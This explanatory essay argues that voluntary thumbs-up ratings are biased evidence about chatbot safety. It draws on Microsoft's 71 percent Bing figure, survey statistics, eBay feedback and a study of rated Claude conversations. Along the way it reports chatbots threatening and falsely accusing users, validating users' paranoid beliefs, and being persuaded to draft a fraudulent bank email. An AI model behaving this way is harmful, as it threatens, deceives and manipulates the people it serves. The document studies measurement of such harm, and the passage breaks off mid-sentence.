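# What voluntary thumbs-up ratings from early adopters reveal about chatbot safety

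## The 71 percent figure and how a thumbs-up rate is made

Most chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. Users can click one or ignore both. Companies count the clicks to find out which answers people liked, use some of them to train later models, and occasionally publish a figure as a sign of how a product is doing. That figure is usually the thumbs-up rate, which is the number of thumbs-up clicks divided by the total number of clicks on either button. The rate excludes replies that nobody rated.

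A much-repeated early example comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version that added a chat mode and showed summaries written by a language model alongside the ordinary search results. On the night of 15 February, according to GeekWire, the company published its account of the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The headline result was that "71% of you" had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up.

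### The first week of the new Bing

"You" meant early adopters, people who start using a product in its first months or sign up to try it before general release. Microsoft (2023) launched the new Bing as a limited preview on desktop computers and invited everybody else to try sample queries and sign up. Over a million people signed up within 48 hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why you don't have the new Bing with ChatGPT yet* reported that the company gave priority to people who had made Bing their default search engine and Microsoft's Edge their default browser, and who had the Bing app on their phones. The preview soon had testers in 169 countries, but in all of them people got in faster if they already used Microsoft's products or switched to them.

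Microsoft's first-week post also said that in chat sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies that were unhelpful or out of line with "our designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes took on the user's tone. It added that this behavior took a lot of prompting to produce, "so most of you won't run into it".

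Some early users were already complaining about Bing by 14 February, when *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) reported their complaints. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison collected examples in a blog post titled with one of Bing's own lines, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first" (Willison, 2023). *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (Axios, 2023) added more on 16 February. Bing had told journalists at The Verge that it was spying on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, which it almost certainly could not do, and had produced vows of revenge against a student who had extracted some of its instructions.

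Bing's chatbot had also declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. A week before publishing *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), Roose had written that Bing had replaced Google as a favourite search engine. Roose could honestly have given the search answers a thumbs up and still come away from the chat mode frightened. On 17 February, the Associated Press published its own exchange, in which Bing compared the reporter to Hitler (Fortune, 2023). The chatbot also claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s, according to the AP story carried by KTVZ.

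That same Friday, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn defined as one question and its reply, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. Microsoft first raised the limits the following Tuesday, 21 February, to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports that the limits were 30 and 300 by 1 June.

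When Microsoft announced the cap, it said only about 1 percent of chat conversations had 50 or more messages. Fifteen questions with their replies make about 30 messages, so the share of chats long enough to run into the problem must have been at least that large. A month after launch, Mehdi reported in *The New Bing and Edge* that there had been more than 45 million chats, at roughly three per session, or about 15 million sessions. "Most of you won't run into it" could therefore be true even if many thousands of people did.

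Microsoft offered the 71 percent as product feedback, not as proof of safety, and had a separate programme to test for harm. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) says that red teams (testers who attack a system to find its failures) worked on the product before and after release. Staff also wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, had a second AI system play the user, and had the language model GPT-4 label the transcripts, after adjusting its guidelines until its labels largely agreed with human ones. This process measured harm without using thumbs ratings. But it measured how often Bing failed on scripts that experts had thought to write, which can differ greatly from how often the public received harmful replies. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Fortune later reported that a user in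 India had received similarly hostile replies from an earlier version months before.

Still, Microsoft linked positive feedback to wider access. On 22 February, it wrote in *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023) that it had admitted more than a million people "based on strong and positive product feedback and engagement", and it repeated the 71 percent figure three sentences later. In May, Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing and feedback critical to its ability to open the product to more users. Neither statement shows that thumbs-up ratings alone decided the expansion, but both show why it matters what such a figure can be evidence for. The same question arose with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

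### 71 percent of what?

News reports disagreed about what the 71 percent was a percentage of. Thurrott's *Microsoft Acknowledges Feedback on its New Bing AI Chatbot* reported it as a percentage of users. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft shares positive and negative feedback on the new Bing AI search* (2023) reported it as a percentage of searches. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* reported it as a percentage of the feedback received.

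These are very different claims. In a hypothetical preview, 1,000 users see 20,000 AI answers in total, but only 100 users rate any. They give 400 ratings, of which 284 are thumbs-up, and 90 of the 100 users give at least one thumbs-up.

| Reading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of feedback received | 284 of 400 clicks | 71% |
| Share of users who gave a thumbs-up | 90 of 1,000 users | 9% |
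| Share of searches with an AI answer that got a thumbs-up | 284 of 20,000 answers | 1.4% |

Microsoft's phrase "71% of you" appears to refer to users. Read literally, it would mean that at least seven in ten testers clicked a thumb within a week, which is hard to believe given data from other products. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) studied Meta's chatbot BlenderBot and found that 31 percent of users gave any thumbs feedback over about three and a half months. They left it in 19 percent of conversations and on roughly 5 percent of the bot's messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google and found much lower rates, with thumbs on 0.6 percent of turns and 2 percent of conversations.

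So "71 percent of searches" is almost certainly wrong, "71 percent of users" is very probably wrong too, and Windows Central's reading is the one that fits. Microsoft's own sentence begins with "feedback on the answers", which also supports that reading. The figure is still ambiguous because the post gives neither the number of clicks nor the number of people who clicked. If Microsoft counted clicks, a tester who clicked thirty times counts thirty times as much as one who clicked once. If it counted people, it must have had some rule for those who gave both thumbs up and thumbs down.

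OnMSFT's *Microsoft plans changes based on feedback for Bing Chat* (2023) makes an error that matters more for safety, tying the 71 percent to the thumbs buttons "built into the Chat". Microsoft's post ties it to the AI-powered answers, and the restatement of 22 February ties it to "search and answers capabilities". Microsoft reported only "healthy engagement" and questions per session for the chat mode. The love declarations and the threats came from chat, so the 71 percent measured a different part of the product.

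### From a conversation to a percentage

A *population* is the whole set of things someone wants to know about, such as every conversation people have with a chatbot in a given month. A *sample* is the part they examine. *Bias* is an error that pushes the sample's result in one direction. If a company picks 1,000 conversations at random, its result will be slightly too high or too low by chance, and a larger sample shrinks that error. If it examines only conversations that people chose to rate, and those went better than the rest, the result will be too high however many ratings it collects.

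Microsoft's own researchers later drew this distinction on the same product. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) took two samples of about 100,000 Bing Copilot conversations, one at random and one from conversations with at least one thumb. They did most of their analysis on the random sample because of the "potential for strong selection bias" in the other. Thumbs still seem to carry information about whether people got what they asked for. Kinds of work with a higher share of positive feedback also tended to be those where an AI judge found that Copilot had completed the task, with a correlation above 0.75.

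For a Bing conversation to count towards the published figure, the person first has to be in the preview. People who never heard of the preview, did not care to sign up, or were low on the waiting list have no conversations to rate, so the figure leaves out whatever would have happened to them.

Then the person has to use the feature the company is counting, and early users may use it in unusual ways. Microsoft's *Bing preview experience guide* (2023) told testers that not every query would produce an AI summary, and showed them a setting that made summaries more frequent. Enthusiasts who changed the setting saw more AI answers and so had more chances to rate them. First-week ratings also can't show problems that build with habit, because no one has yet relied on the product for months.

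Next, the user has to notice the button. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Among the 78 who had not given feedback through the interface and said why, the most common reason was not knowing that they could (about 35 percent). Cooper and Zafiroglu say the sample does not represent any particular group. It leans towards people who follow AI closely, and I expect others to miss the buttons more often.

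People who follow AI less closely probably miss the buttons more often.

Users who notice a problem may still not rate it. Nam and colleagues say ratings are scarce because people in the middle of a task do not want to stop and give one. Those who do stop may be rating unusual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cautions that its own thumbs data may come mostly from conversations users found notably helpful or notably problematic, which would over-represent both extremes. The thumbs-up rate could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether users are more likely to rate good conversations or bad ones. Bing's preview guide listed the thumbs among the ways to report unsafe results, but for harmful content it advised testers to click a separate flag icon or the general feedback button. A tester who followed that advice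 reported the harm without lowering the thumbs-up rate.

The last step, averaging the clicks, discards the reasons behind them. In the BlenderBot data, users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6 percent of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2 percent, for a thumbs-up rate of about 54 percent. Most of the thumbs-down were for nonsensical replies (1.04 percent of messages) or off-topic ones (0.85 percent), while inappropriate replies accounted for 0.1 percent of messages. If an update halved the complaints about nonsense but doubled those about inappropriate replies, and nothing else changed, the thumbs-up rate would rise to about 59 percent.

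### The rate a safety decision needs

A company deciding whether to admit another million people needs to know the harmful-interaction rate rather than the thumbs-up rate. The harmful-interaction rate is the share of all conversations in a given period and population, including unrated ones, that meet a specified definition and severity of harm. These details need to be stated because changing any of them can greatly change the rate for the same product.

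The rate of harm depends on the unit counted. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, each conversation has ten replies, and a bad conversation contains one bad reply. The rate is then 0.01 percent of messages but 0.1 percent of conversations. A person who has 200 conversations a year has about an 18 percent chance of at least one bad one, if bad conversations are distributed randomly. If they are concentrated among the same few people, far fewer users are affected, but those users fare much worse. The conversation is a sensible default unit because some harm develops over an exchange and isn't contained in any single message, but finding out how many users are affected requires a separate count.

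The period matters because Microsoft was changing Bing daily during the preview, and after 17 February users could no longer ask 15 questions in one session. A rate from the first week would not have described the chatbot people were using in the second. The population matters too, because a rate among people who queued for a preview need not hold for those who later find the chatbot built into their browser.

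Severity is the hardest to define. Replies outside Microsoft's "designed tone" include a sulky remark about the date as well as a threat to expose a reporter. The Verge's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar* noted that some testers enjoyed watching Bing misbehave. Counting every rude reply could give a rate hundreds of times higher than counting only threats, and a company could quote either rate in good faith.

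For Bing, a properly stated question might be, "What share of all chat sessions that preview users held from 8 to 14 February 2023 contained a threat against the user?" To answer it, somebody would have to examine sessions from the whole preview, including the great majority that users didn't rate.

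## Selection bias: who rates and whose experience is missing

Most chatbot conversations end without a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the unrated conversations went better or worse than the rated ones, the thumbs-up rate has *selection bias*, the error that arises when the cases someone sees differ from the cases they want to know about.

*Volunteer bias* can arise before anyone opens the chatbot, when people choose for themselves to enter a study, trial or preview, as Bing's first testers did. After the conversation ends, *nonresponse bias* can arise if people who leave ratings differ from those who don't on the thing being measured. A tester who read a threat and closed the window without rating the conversation contributed to nonresponse bias, because the thumbs-up rate leaves that conversation out.

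A company can check for nonresponse bias by having someone read a sample of the unrated conversations in its logs. It can't check for volunteer bias this way, because it has no logs for people who never joined. If Microsoft had persuaded every tester to rate every answer, it would have eliminated nonresponse bias but left volunteer bias unchanged.

*Using response probabilities for assessing representativity* (Bethlehem, 2012), a paper for the Dutch statistics office, distinguishes ordinary nonresponse, where a statistician picks people at random and some never answer, from self-selected web surveys, where anyone who finds the questionnaire can fill it in. Thumbs buttons share features of both, because the company shows them beside every reply but doesn't pick users at random or follow up with those who don't rate. Bethlehem arrives at the same formula for the bias in both cases, so the calculation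 doesn't depend on how thumbs ratings are classified.

### The bias formula

Each interaction has a *rating propensity* p, the probability that the user rates it. Let y be 1 if the interaction satisfied the user and 0 if it did not. Suppose for now that users who rate do so honestly, giving a thumbs-up when satisfied and a thumbs-down when not.

Adding up p over all interactions gives the expected number of ratings. Adding up p × y gives the expected number of thumbs-up, since the unsatisfying interactions contribute zero. The thumbs-up rate is therefore about

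mean of (p × y) ÷ mean of p

The true satisfaction rate is the mean of y. Subtracting it from the thumbs-up rate gives

bias ≈ [mean of (p × y) − mean of p × mean of y] ÷ mean of p

The expression in brackets is the covariance of rating propensity and satisfaction, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The bias of the raters' average is therefore approximately this covariance divided by the mean propensity. The formula is approximate because the number of people who click varies by chance, but with thousands of clicks the error is negligible.

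Suppose a chatbot has 10 million interactions in a month, half of which satisfy the user. Users rate 1.1 percent of the satisfying interactions and 0.9 percent of the rest, giving 55,000 thumbs-up and 45,000 thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate is 55 percent, five percentage points above the true satisfaction rate of 50 percent. The covariance calculation gives the same bias. The mean propensity to rate, p, is 0.01. If y is 1 for a satisfying interaction and 0 otherwise, the mean of p × y is half of 0.011, or 0.0055. The covariance is 0.0055 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005, and dividing it by the mean propensity of 0.01 gives a bias of 0.05.

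The bias is zero if the propensity to rate is uncorrelated with satisfaction, even if users rate only one interaction in a thousand, or if every interaction has the same propensity. Otherwise, a low mean propensity magnifies whatever covariance there is. Bethlehem calculates the largest possible bias. For Statistics Netherlands' own surveys, which have response rates of around 60 percent, it is about 0.8 standard deviations of whatever the survey measures. For the Dutch web survey 21minuten.nl, which attracted about 170,000 volunteers in 2006, or 1.3 percent of the country's adults, it is about 8.6 standard deviations. The actual bias may be far smaller, but a large bias is possible when the response rate is 1 percent.

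Getting more people to click reduces the bias only if the extra clicks come disproportionately from the group that rated less often. If a brighter button doubled both propensities in the example, to 2.2 and 1.8 percent, the covariance would double along with the mean, so the thumbs-up rate would still be 55 percent.

### What the 71 percent could mean

For a yes-or-no rating, the formula can be written in terms of odds. Microsoft's 71 percent means 71 thumbs-up for every 29 thumbs-down, or odds of 2.45 to 1. Those odds equal the true odds of satisfaction multiplied by the ratio of satisfied users' likelihood of leaving a rating to that of dissatisfied users. If that ratio were known, dividing 2.45 by it would give the true odds.

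| How likely satisfied users are to rate, compared with dissatisfied users | True satisfaction behind a 71% thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| 5 times as likely | 33% |
| 2.45 times as likely | 50% |
| Equally likely | 71% |
| Half as likely | 83% |
| One fifth as likely | 92% |

The 71 percent figure is equally consistent with every row. If a company assumes that neither group is more than twice as likely to rate as the other, it can narrow the range to between 55 and 83 percent. That would be a decent estimate of popularity, but the company would need evidence other than the clicks to justify the factor of two.

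Without assumptions about the unrated answers, the 71 percent thumbs-up figure rules out almost no level of overall satisfaction. If users rated 1 percent of Bing's AI answers, thumbs-up clicks cover only 0.71 percent of all answers. True satisfaction could then be anywhere from 0.7 percent, if every unrated answer disappointed its user, to 99.7 percent, if every unrated answer pleased its user. Neither extreme is plausible, but we know that from general knowledge about people and search engines, not from the ratings. Had users rated 60 percent of answers, the same calculation would have given a range of 43 to 83 percent.

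One percent is a guess, since Microsoft didn't publish the share. It falls between the 5 percent of messages in Meta's BlenderBot data and the 0.6 percent of turns in the study of Google's coding assistant. Both figures come from the companies' own logs, not from an independent count, and neither product is a general assistant like ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu noted that the number of ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback was not freely available. The exact share matters little here because even at 5 percent, the range with no assumptions would run from about 4 to 99 percent.

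### Why more ratings do not help

A hundred thousand ratings still sounds like a lot of evidence, when opinion polls get by with a thousand people. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why size counts for so little when people select themselves. For any average taken from part of a population,

error = r × √[(1 − f) ÷ f] × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the data cover, and σ is the standard deviation of the thing measured, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The term r, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and having a high value. For thumbs ratings, it is the correlation between whether an interaction was rated and whether it satisfied the user.

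The identity is closely related to Bethlehem's formula, but it is exact because it uses whether each person rated (1 or 0) instead of their propensity to rate. It requires no assumption about how the ratings came about, because it only rearranges the difference between two averages.

In the example of the 10 million interactions, f is 0.01, so the middle term is √99, or about 9.95. With σ at 0.5 and an error of 0.05, r is about 0.01. That is large for this setting, although most researchers would dismiss a correlation of that size. When so few interactions have ratings, r can't exceed about 0.1, and reaching that maximum would require that only satisfied users ever rated. A random sample from a population of 10 million would produce a correlation of around 0.0003 by chance, roughly a thirtieth of the size.

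Meng converts this into an equivalent sample size. A random sample of 100 interactions typically misses the truth by about five percentage points, since 0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.05. The 100,000 ratings miss by the same amount, so they are about as accurate as a random sample of 100. Someone with that random sample would know to report a margin of error of about ten points either way. But someone who treated the 100,000 clicks as random would report 55 percent, give or take 0.3 points, and feel certain that most interactions had satisfied people.

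Growth makes this worse, an effect Meng calls the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the chatbot reached 100 million interactions and users had the same propensities to rate, it would collect a million ratings. The thumbs-up rate would still be 55 percent and the ratings would still be only as informative as a random sample of about 100, but the apparent margin of error would shrink to 0.1 percentage points.

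Meng uses the 2016 US presidential election as an example. In a large pre-election study, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, meaning Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to report their preference. At that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would have been as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

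Meng could calculate r because the election result provided the correct figure to compare with the sample's estimate. He couldn't have calculated it from the sample alone, which included no nonrespondents to compare with the people who responded. A chatbot company has no such result to check its thumbs ratings against. To find r, it would have to measure satisfaction across a random sample of rated and unrated interactions, but it could then use that sample to estimate satisfaction directly, without needing r.

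### What happens in real surveys

The algebra doesn't show how large the correlation usually is, but evidence from surveys that begin with a random sample is more reassuring than the worst cases suggest. *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, one by Groves (2006) and one by Groves and Peytcheva (2008). Both found that the amount of nonresponse was not a good indicator of the amount of nonresponse bias. This fits the formula, in which the response rate is only the denominator. A survey that most people ignore can still be accurate if their reasons for ignoring it are unrelated to its questions.

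Jabkowski and colleagues then tested the point on 776 European surveys conducted since 1999, all of which began with a probability sample, in which everyone has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Response rates fell considerably over the period, for example from about 61 to 51 percent in the European Social Survey. To measure bias without an outside benchmark, they looked at respondents who lived in two-person households with a partner of the opposite sex. Half of such people must be women, so any departure from half points to a problem with who responded. The departures did not grow as response rates fell, and they were not systematically larger in surveys with lower response rates.

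This finding offers little reassurance about thumbs ratings, because a survey can represent men and women equally well and still over-represent contented people. The surveys were also high-quality, with about half the people approached taking part, and Jabkowski and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result holds at very low response rates. They also cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers that did find more bias where response rates were lower. A company therefore can't tell from a 1 percent rating rate alone whether its thumbs ratings are badly biased or roughly right.

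Very large surveys have badly overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the US. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose. The Delphi research group's Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later compiled the actual numbers from state and local offices, which gave researchers a rare benchmark. By May 2021, the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high and the Census survey 14 points too high. A much smaller online survey by Axios and Ipsos, with a different design, overstated uptake by only 5 points, according to *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding*.

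*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply defending the large surveys, fairly objects that a large value of Meng's correlation does not prove that the wrong people responded. The correlation is calculated from the total error, so it reflects every kind of mistake, including misreported answers. The reply also argues that a survey can estimate a level poorly and still be useful for other purposes, such as tracking trends.

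Both points apply to chatbots. If the people who rate and their reasons for rating stay roughly the same from week to week, a sudden fall in the thumbs-up rate is a useful warning, even when the rate is a poor measure of overall satisfaction. But they don't stay the same during a preview. Microsoft was admitting new users and changing Bing daily, so a shift in the rate could reflect changes to the chatbot or a different mix of users.

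### Silent customers on eBay

Satisfaction has no official records to check a survey against, as vaccination does, so unhappy people who stay silent are harder to detect. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, found a way to detect them on the auction site eBay. They collected data on 51,062 rare coin auctions held between April and September 2002. After each sale, the buyer and the seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. Buyers left a comment on 68 percent of the auctions, and 99 percent of those comments were positive.

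Buyers and sellers could both comment on every sale, so one person's comment gives a clue to what the other's silence means. Sellers were silent more often when something had gone wrong. They left no comment about 16 percent of the time when the buyer's comment was positive, and about 44 percent of the time when it was neutral or negative.

Dellarocas and Wood used that clue to estimate how common each outcome was and how often people reported it. They assumed that each side of a sale had a good, mediocre or bad outcome, and that people either reported it truthfully or said nothing. They then worked out how often each combination of comments and silences should occur for any given set of outcome shares and reporting probabilities, and searched for the set that best fitted the data.

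In this basic model, satisfied buyers left feedback 82 percent of the time, very dissatisfied buyers 41 percent and mildly dissatisfied buyers only about 2 percent. A fuller model also used the timing of comments, to allow for people returning praise or criticism in kind. Under that model, an estimated 78.9 percent of buyers were satisfied, 20.4 percent mildly dissatisfied and 0.7 percent very dissatisfied. So although 99 percent of the feedback was positive, about one sale in five left the buyer dissatisfied, nearly always mildly.

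The estimate assumes that buyers leave honest feedback, which would not hold if disappointed buyers left positive comments to be polite. The 41 percent is also imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 77 percent) because the data include few very unhappy buyers. But later figures suggest the same pattern without relying on a model. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that in October 2011, 0.39 percent of eBay's 44 million US transactions received negative feedback (about 170,000), while users opened a formal dispute over 1 percent (about 440,000).

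In the basic model, satisfied buyers were roughly 20 times as likely to leave feedback as all dissatisfied buyers taken together. If the same ratio held for Bing, 71 percent approval would correspond to 11 percent satisfaction. That result is better treated as a reason not to apply the ratio to Bing than as an estimate. eBay users had a reason to withhold bad ratings, since the other party could see them and retaliate. A chatbot doesn't rate its users, so they don't face that risk. This also means Dellarocas and Wood's method won't work on thumbs ratings, because it needs a second person who took part in the exchange and might have commented on it.

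eBay also offers some evidence in favour of biased ratings. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of how buyers learn from reviews to eBay's internal data. After 25 transactions, buyers could correctly predict which type of seller they were dealing with more than 95 percent of the time, despite the bias. Ratings that greatly overstate how satisfied everyone is can still separate better sellers from worse ones, if the bias affects all sellers in much the same way. By the same reasoning, thumbs could help a company find the topics its chatbot handles worst while giving it a poor idea of how many conversations go badly.

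### Who rates chatbots

There is much less evidence about the people who rate chatbots. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) say that user research on these feedback tools is scarce and call the ChatGPT survey by Cooper and Zafiroglu a notable exception.

Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited their 526 respondents through social media, AI forums and the paid survey platform Prolific, where they screened people for chatbot use and feedback. Three quarters of the respondents had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point. This is weak evidence of how many ordinary users give ratings, because the researchers sought out people who gave feedback.

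Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs, though the association was weak. This could happen even if daily users are no keener to rate, because they have more chances to do so. Suppose everyone has a 1 percent chance of clicking a thumb on any day they use ChatGPT. After 100 days, about 63 percent of daily users will have clicked at least once, compared with about 13 percent of weekly users.

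Heavy users would probably supply most of the ratings, which matters if a company wants to know about people and not just interactions. Someone who finds a chatbot useful may return hundreds of times and leave dozens of thumbs-up, while someone who has a frightening first conversation may leave one thumbs-down, or none, and never return.

The 152 respondents who had written comments to OpenAI also gave their reasons for the most recent one. The main reasons were contributing to AI development, commenting on a particular use, reporting bugs and suggesting features. Expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed reasons. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it specifically asked for feedback on harmful outputs and ran a competition to encourage such feedback, with $500 in credits for winners.

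Cooper and Zafiroglu think the interface steered people towards commenting on performance. That may be right, but the survey can't exclude the simpler explanation that few respondents had seen anything harmful. Determining whether people saw little harm or were unwilling to complain about it requires knowing what happened in the conversations. The survey question also covered only written comments, so it doesn't explain why people click a thumb and write nothing.

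Cooper and Zafiroglu acknowledge that their survey sample was unrepresentative and that they relied on people's recollections because they had no access to the feedback itself. They also surveyed early adopters in the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, when about 15 percent of American adults had tried it. They warn that later users may give different feedback for different reasons.

They also identify a group that no survey of users would reach. ChatGPT's interface lets people rate responses only after they have prompted it, so a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime in someone else's conversation can't rate that response. Neither can the recipient of a cruel message that a user wrote with the chatbot's help. If the user was happy with the result, the harm may even appear in the data as a thumbs-up.

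### When the problem is serious

For safety, the most important question is whether people who run into a serious problem use the thumbs to report it. Frik and colleagues, a team of academic researchers and eBay employees, have some early evidence that they may not. The team built a prototype feedback tool for eBay's AI features and tested it with 13 eBay users. The researchers asked each participant to watch a clip of an AI feature, imagine a problem with it, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive response, and show how they would tell eBay about it.

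Participants readily chose the thumbs to give feedback on an unhelpful or irrelevant response. When they considered a problem serious, such as a potentially harmful response, some at first skipped the thumbs and searched menus for a way to report it, looked for customer support, or wanted to raise it with the chatbot itself. This was especially common among people who thought the thumbs were just a vote and didn't realise that clicking one would open a form for details.

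Thirteen people imagining problems on a shopping site can't establish how often users look for another way to report one. The participants were aged 36 to 70, all used eBay, and more than a third used its AI features less than once a year. They were also being watched by a researcher, and people on their own might give up instead. But the behaviour makes sense, because a thumbs-down is a strange way to report a threat. Microsoft's guide directed Bing's testers to a flag icon, rather than the thumbs-down, for harmful content.

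Adding a flag is not an easy fix. When Frik and colleagues placed one next to the thumbs, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. They also found that the feedback forms attached to the thumbs only sometimes listed harm, bias or offensive content as options. If a product had a separate way to report these problems, users might not know to look for it. A company that counts only thumbs would miss reports made that way, as well as users who looked for it and gave up.

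The paper describes user feedback as potentially more representative than the judgements of paid annotators. The pool of possible raters is more representative, since every user can click the buttons, but the study was not designed to test whether the users who do click resemble the rest.

### Correcting for who rated

Companies know the length, language and device of conversations that nobody rated, and can find out the topic. They can use this information to estimate how likely users are to rate each kind of conversation, then give more weight to ratings from the kinds that people seldom rate. Survey statisticians do this routinely, and Bethlehem's paper compares several methods.

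Weighting ratings by device can correct some selection bias, but not all of it. Frik and colleagues found that some products hid the feedback option behind a long press on phones, and that some mobile versions had no feedback option. Suppose half of a chatbot's conversations take place on phones, where 50 percent satisfy the user and users rate 0.2 percent. The other half take place on computers, where 80 percent satisfy the user and users rate 1.8 percent. True satisfaction is 65 percent, but nine in ten ratings come from computers, so the thumbs-up rate is 77 percent if the rated conversations on each device are typical. Giving phones and computers equal weight brings the estimate back to 65 percent.

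The weighted estimate is exactly right because the example assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same device are equally likely to rate. If satisfied users were twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate on both devices, the thumbs-up rates would be 67 percent on phones and 89 percent on computers. Weighting the two equally would then give 78 percent, although the true figure would still be 65 percent. Weighting corrects only for characteristics the company has recorded, and it hasn't recorded satisfaction, which is the characteristic most likely to affect whether people rate.

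Vaccine surveys support this caution. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of first-dose uptake in India between May and September 2021 with official records. One was part of a global survey with a median of 25,000 respondents, and its error averaged 37 percent even after its organisers weighted the answers. The other, by the polling firm CVoter, had a median of only 2,700 respondents but an average error of 14 percent.

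### Which way the bias runs

Much of the evidence so far suggests that thumbs-up rates make a product look better than it is. Mildly disappointed eBay buyers almost never left feedback, and some of Frik and colleagues' participants skipped the thumbs buttons when the problem seemed serious. People who give up on a chatbot also stop rating it.

Other biases can make the thumbs-up rate too low. Of the 40 products with AI features that Frik and colleagues inspected, 32 collected feedback. These almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some mobile versions accepted only complaints. A person who gets a good answer in the middle of a task has little reason to stop and say so, while an irritated person may enjoy clicking the thumbs-down. If most people behave this way, true satisfaction is higher than the thumbs-up rate, as in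 the rows of the table where satisfied users are less likely to rate.

Selection bias can also affect estimates of satisfaction and harm differently. Meng stresses that data quality depends on the question, so the same data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, 71 percent of which satisfy the user. If satisfied and unsatisfied users both rate 1 percent of their conversations, the thumbs-up rate is correct. Now suppose that 10,000 of the unsatisfying conversations, or 0.1 percent of the total, were seriously harmful, and that users rate only 0.2 percent of those because they leave or look for somewhere else to complain. The company then receives 20 ratings of harmful conversations among about 100,000 ratings, or 0.02 percent, which is a fifth of the true rate.

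If those people are instead angry enough to rate 5 percent of the harmful conversations, the company receives 500 ratings of them. Harmful conversations then make up 0.5 percent of all rated conversations, five times the true rate. The thumbs-up rate rounds to 71 percent in both cases.

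## Why people approve of conversations that may harm them

If every user rated every conversation honestly, there would be no selection bias, and a company would know exactly how many conversations people approved of. It still wouldn't know how many did harm, because people rate a conversation based only on what they know and care about at the time. People can approve of a harmful conversation for at least four reasons.

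People may never notice the harm. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, describes users who suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were targeting them. Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Someone who leaves that conversation more convinced that they are being targeted will probably feel that Claude helped.

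Harm can also occur after a user rates a conversation. Other users in the study sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote in the chat that they "regretted it instantly". If they had given the draft a thumbs-up before sending it, the rating would have been sincere.

Sometimes the conversation harms someone other than the user. For example, a user who has treated a friend badly tells a chatbot one side of the story, hears that they did nothing wrong, and decides not to apologise. Only the user can rate the conversation, and they found it pleasant.

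Some users want harmful content. A fraudster who persuades a chatbot to write a convincing fake email from a bank, after it first refused, has good reason to give the conversation a thumbs-up.

Reading the complaints first helps a safety team find harmful conversations only if those conversations get a thumbs-down more often than others do. Suppose 1 percent of conversations are harmful, and 85 percent of those get a thumbs-up, compared with 80 percent of the rest. Harmful conversations then make up 1.06 percent of thumbs-up conversations and 0.75 percent of thumbs-down ones. A team that read only the complaints would find harm less often than a team that picked conversations at random.

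### Half a million rated Claude conversations

The main evidence on how people rate such conversations comes from the same study, which Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud published in January 2026. Two of the four work at Anthropic, which receives the text of a conversation when a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. They analyzed 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 for each full month. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8 percent of them.

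A small Claude model first screened out conversations with no bearing on the study, such as debugging, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then acted as the classifier, the automated judge that labels each conversation. It graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of what the paper calls disempowerment potential:

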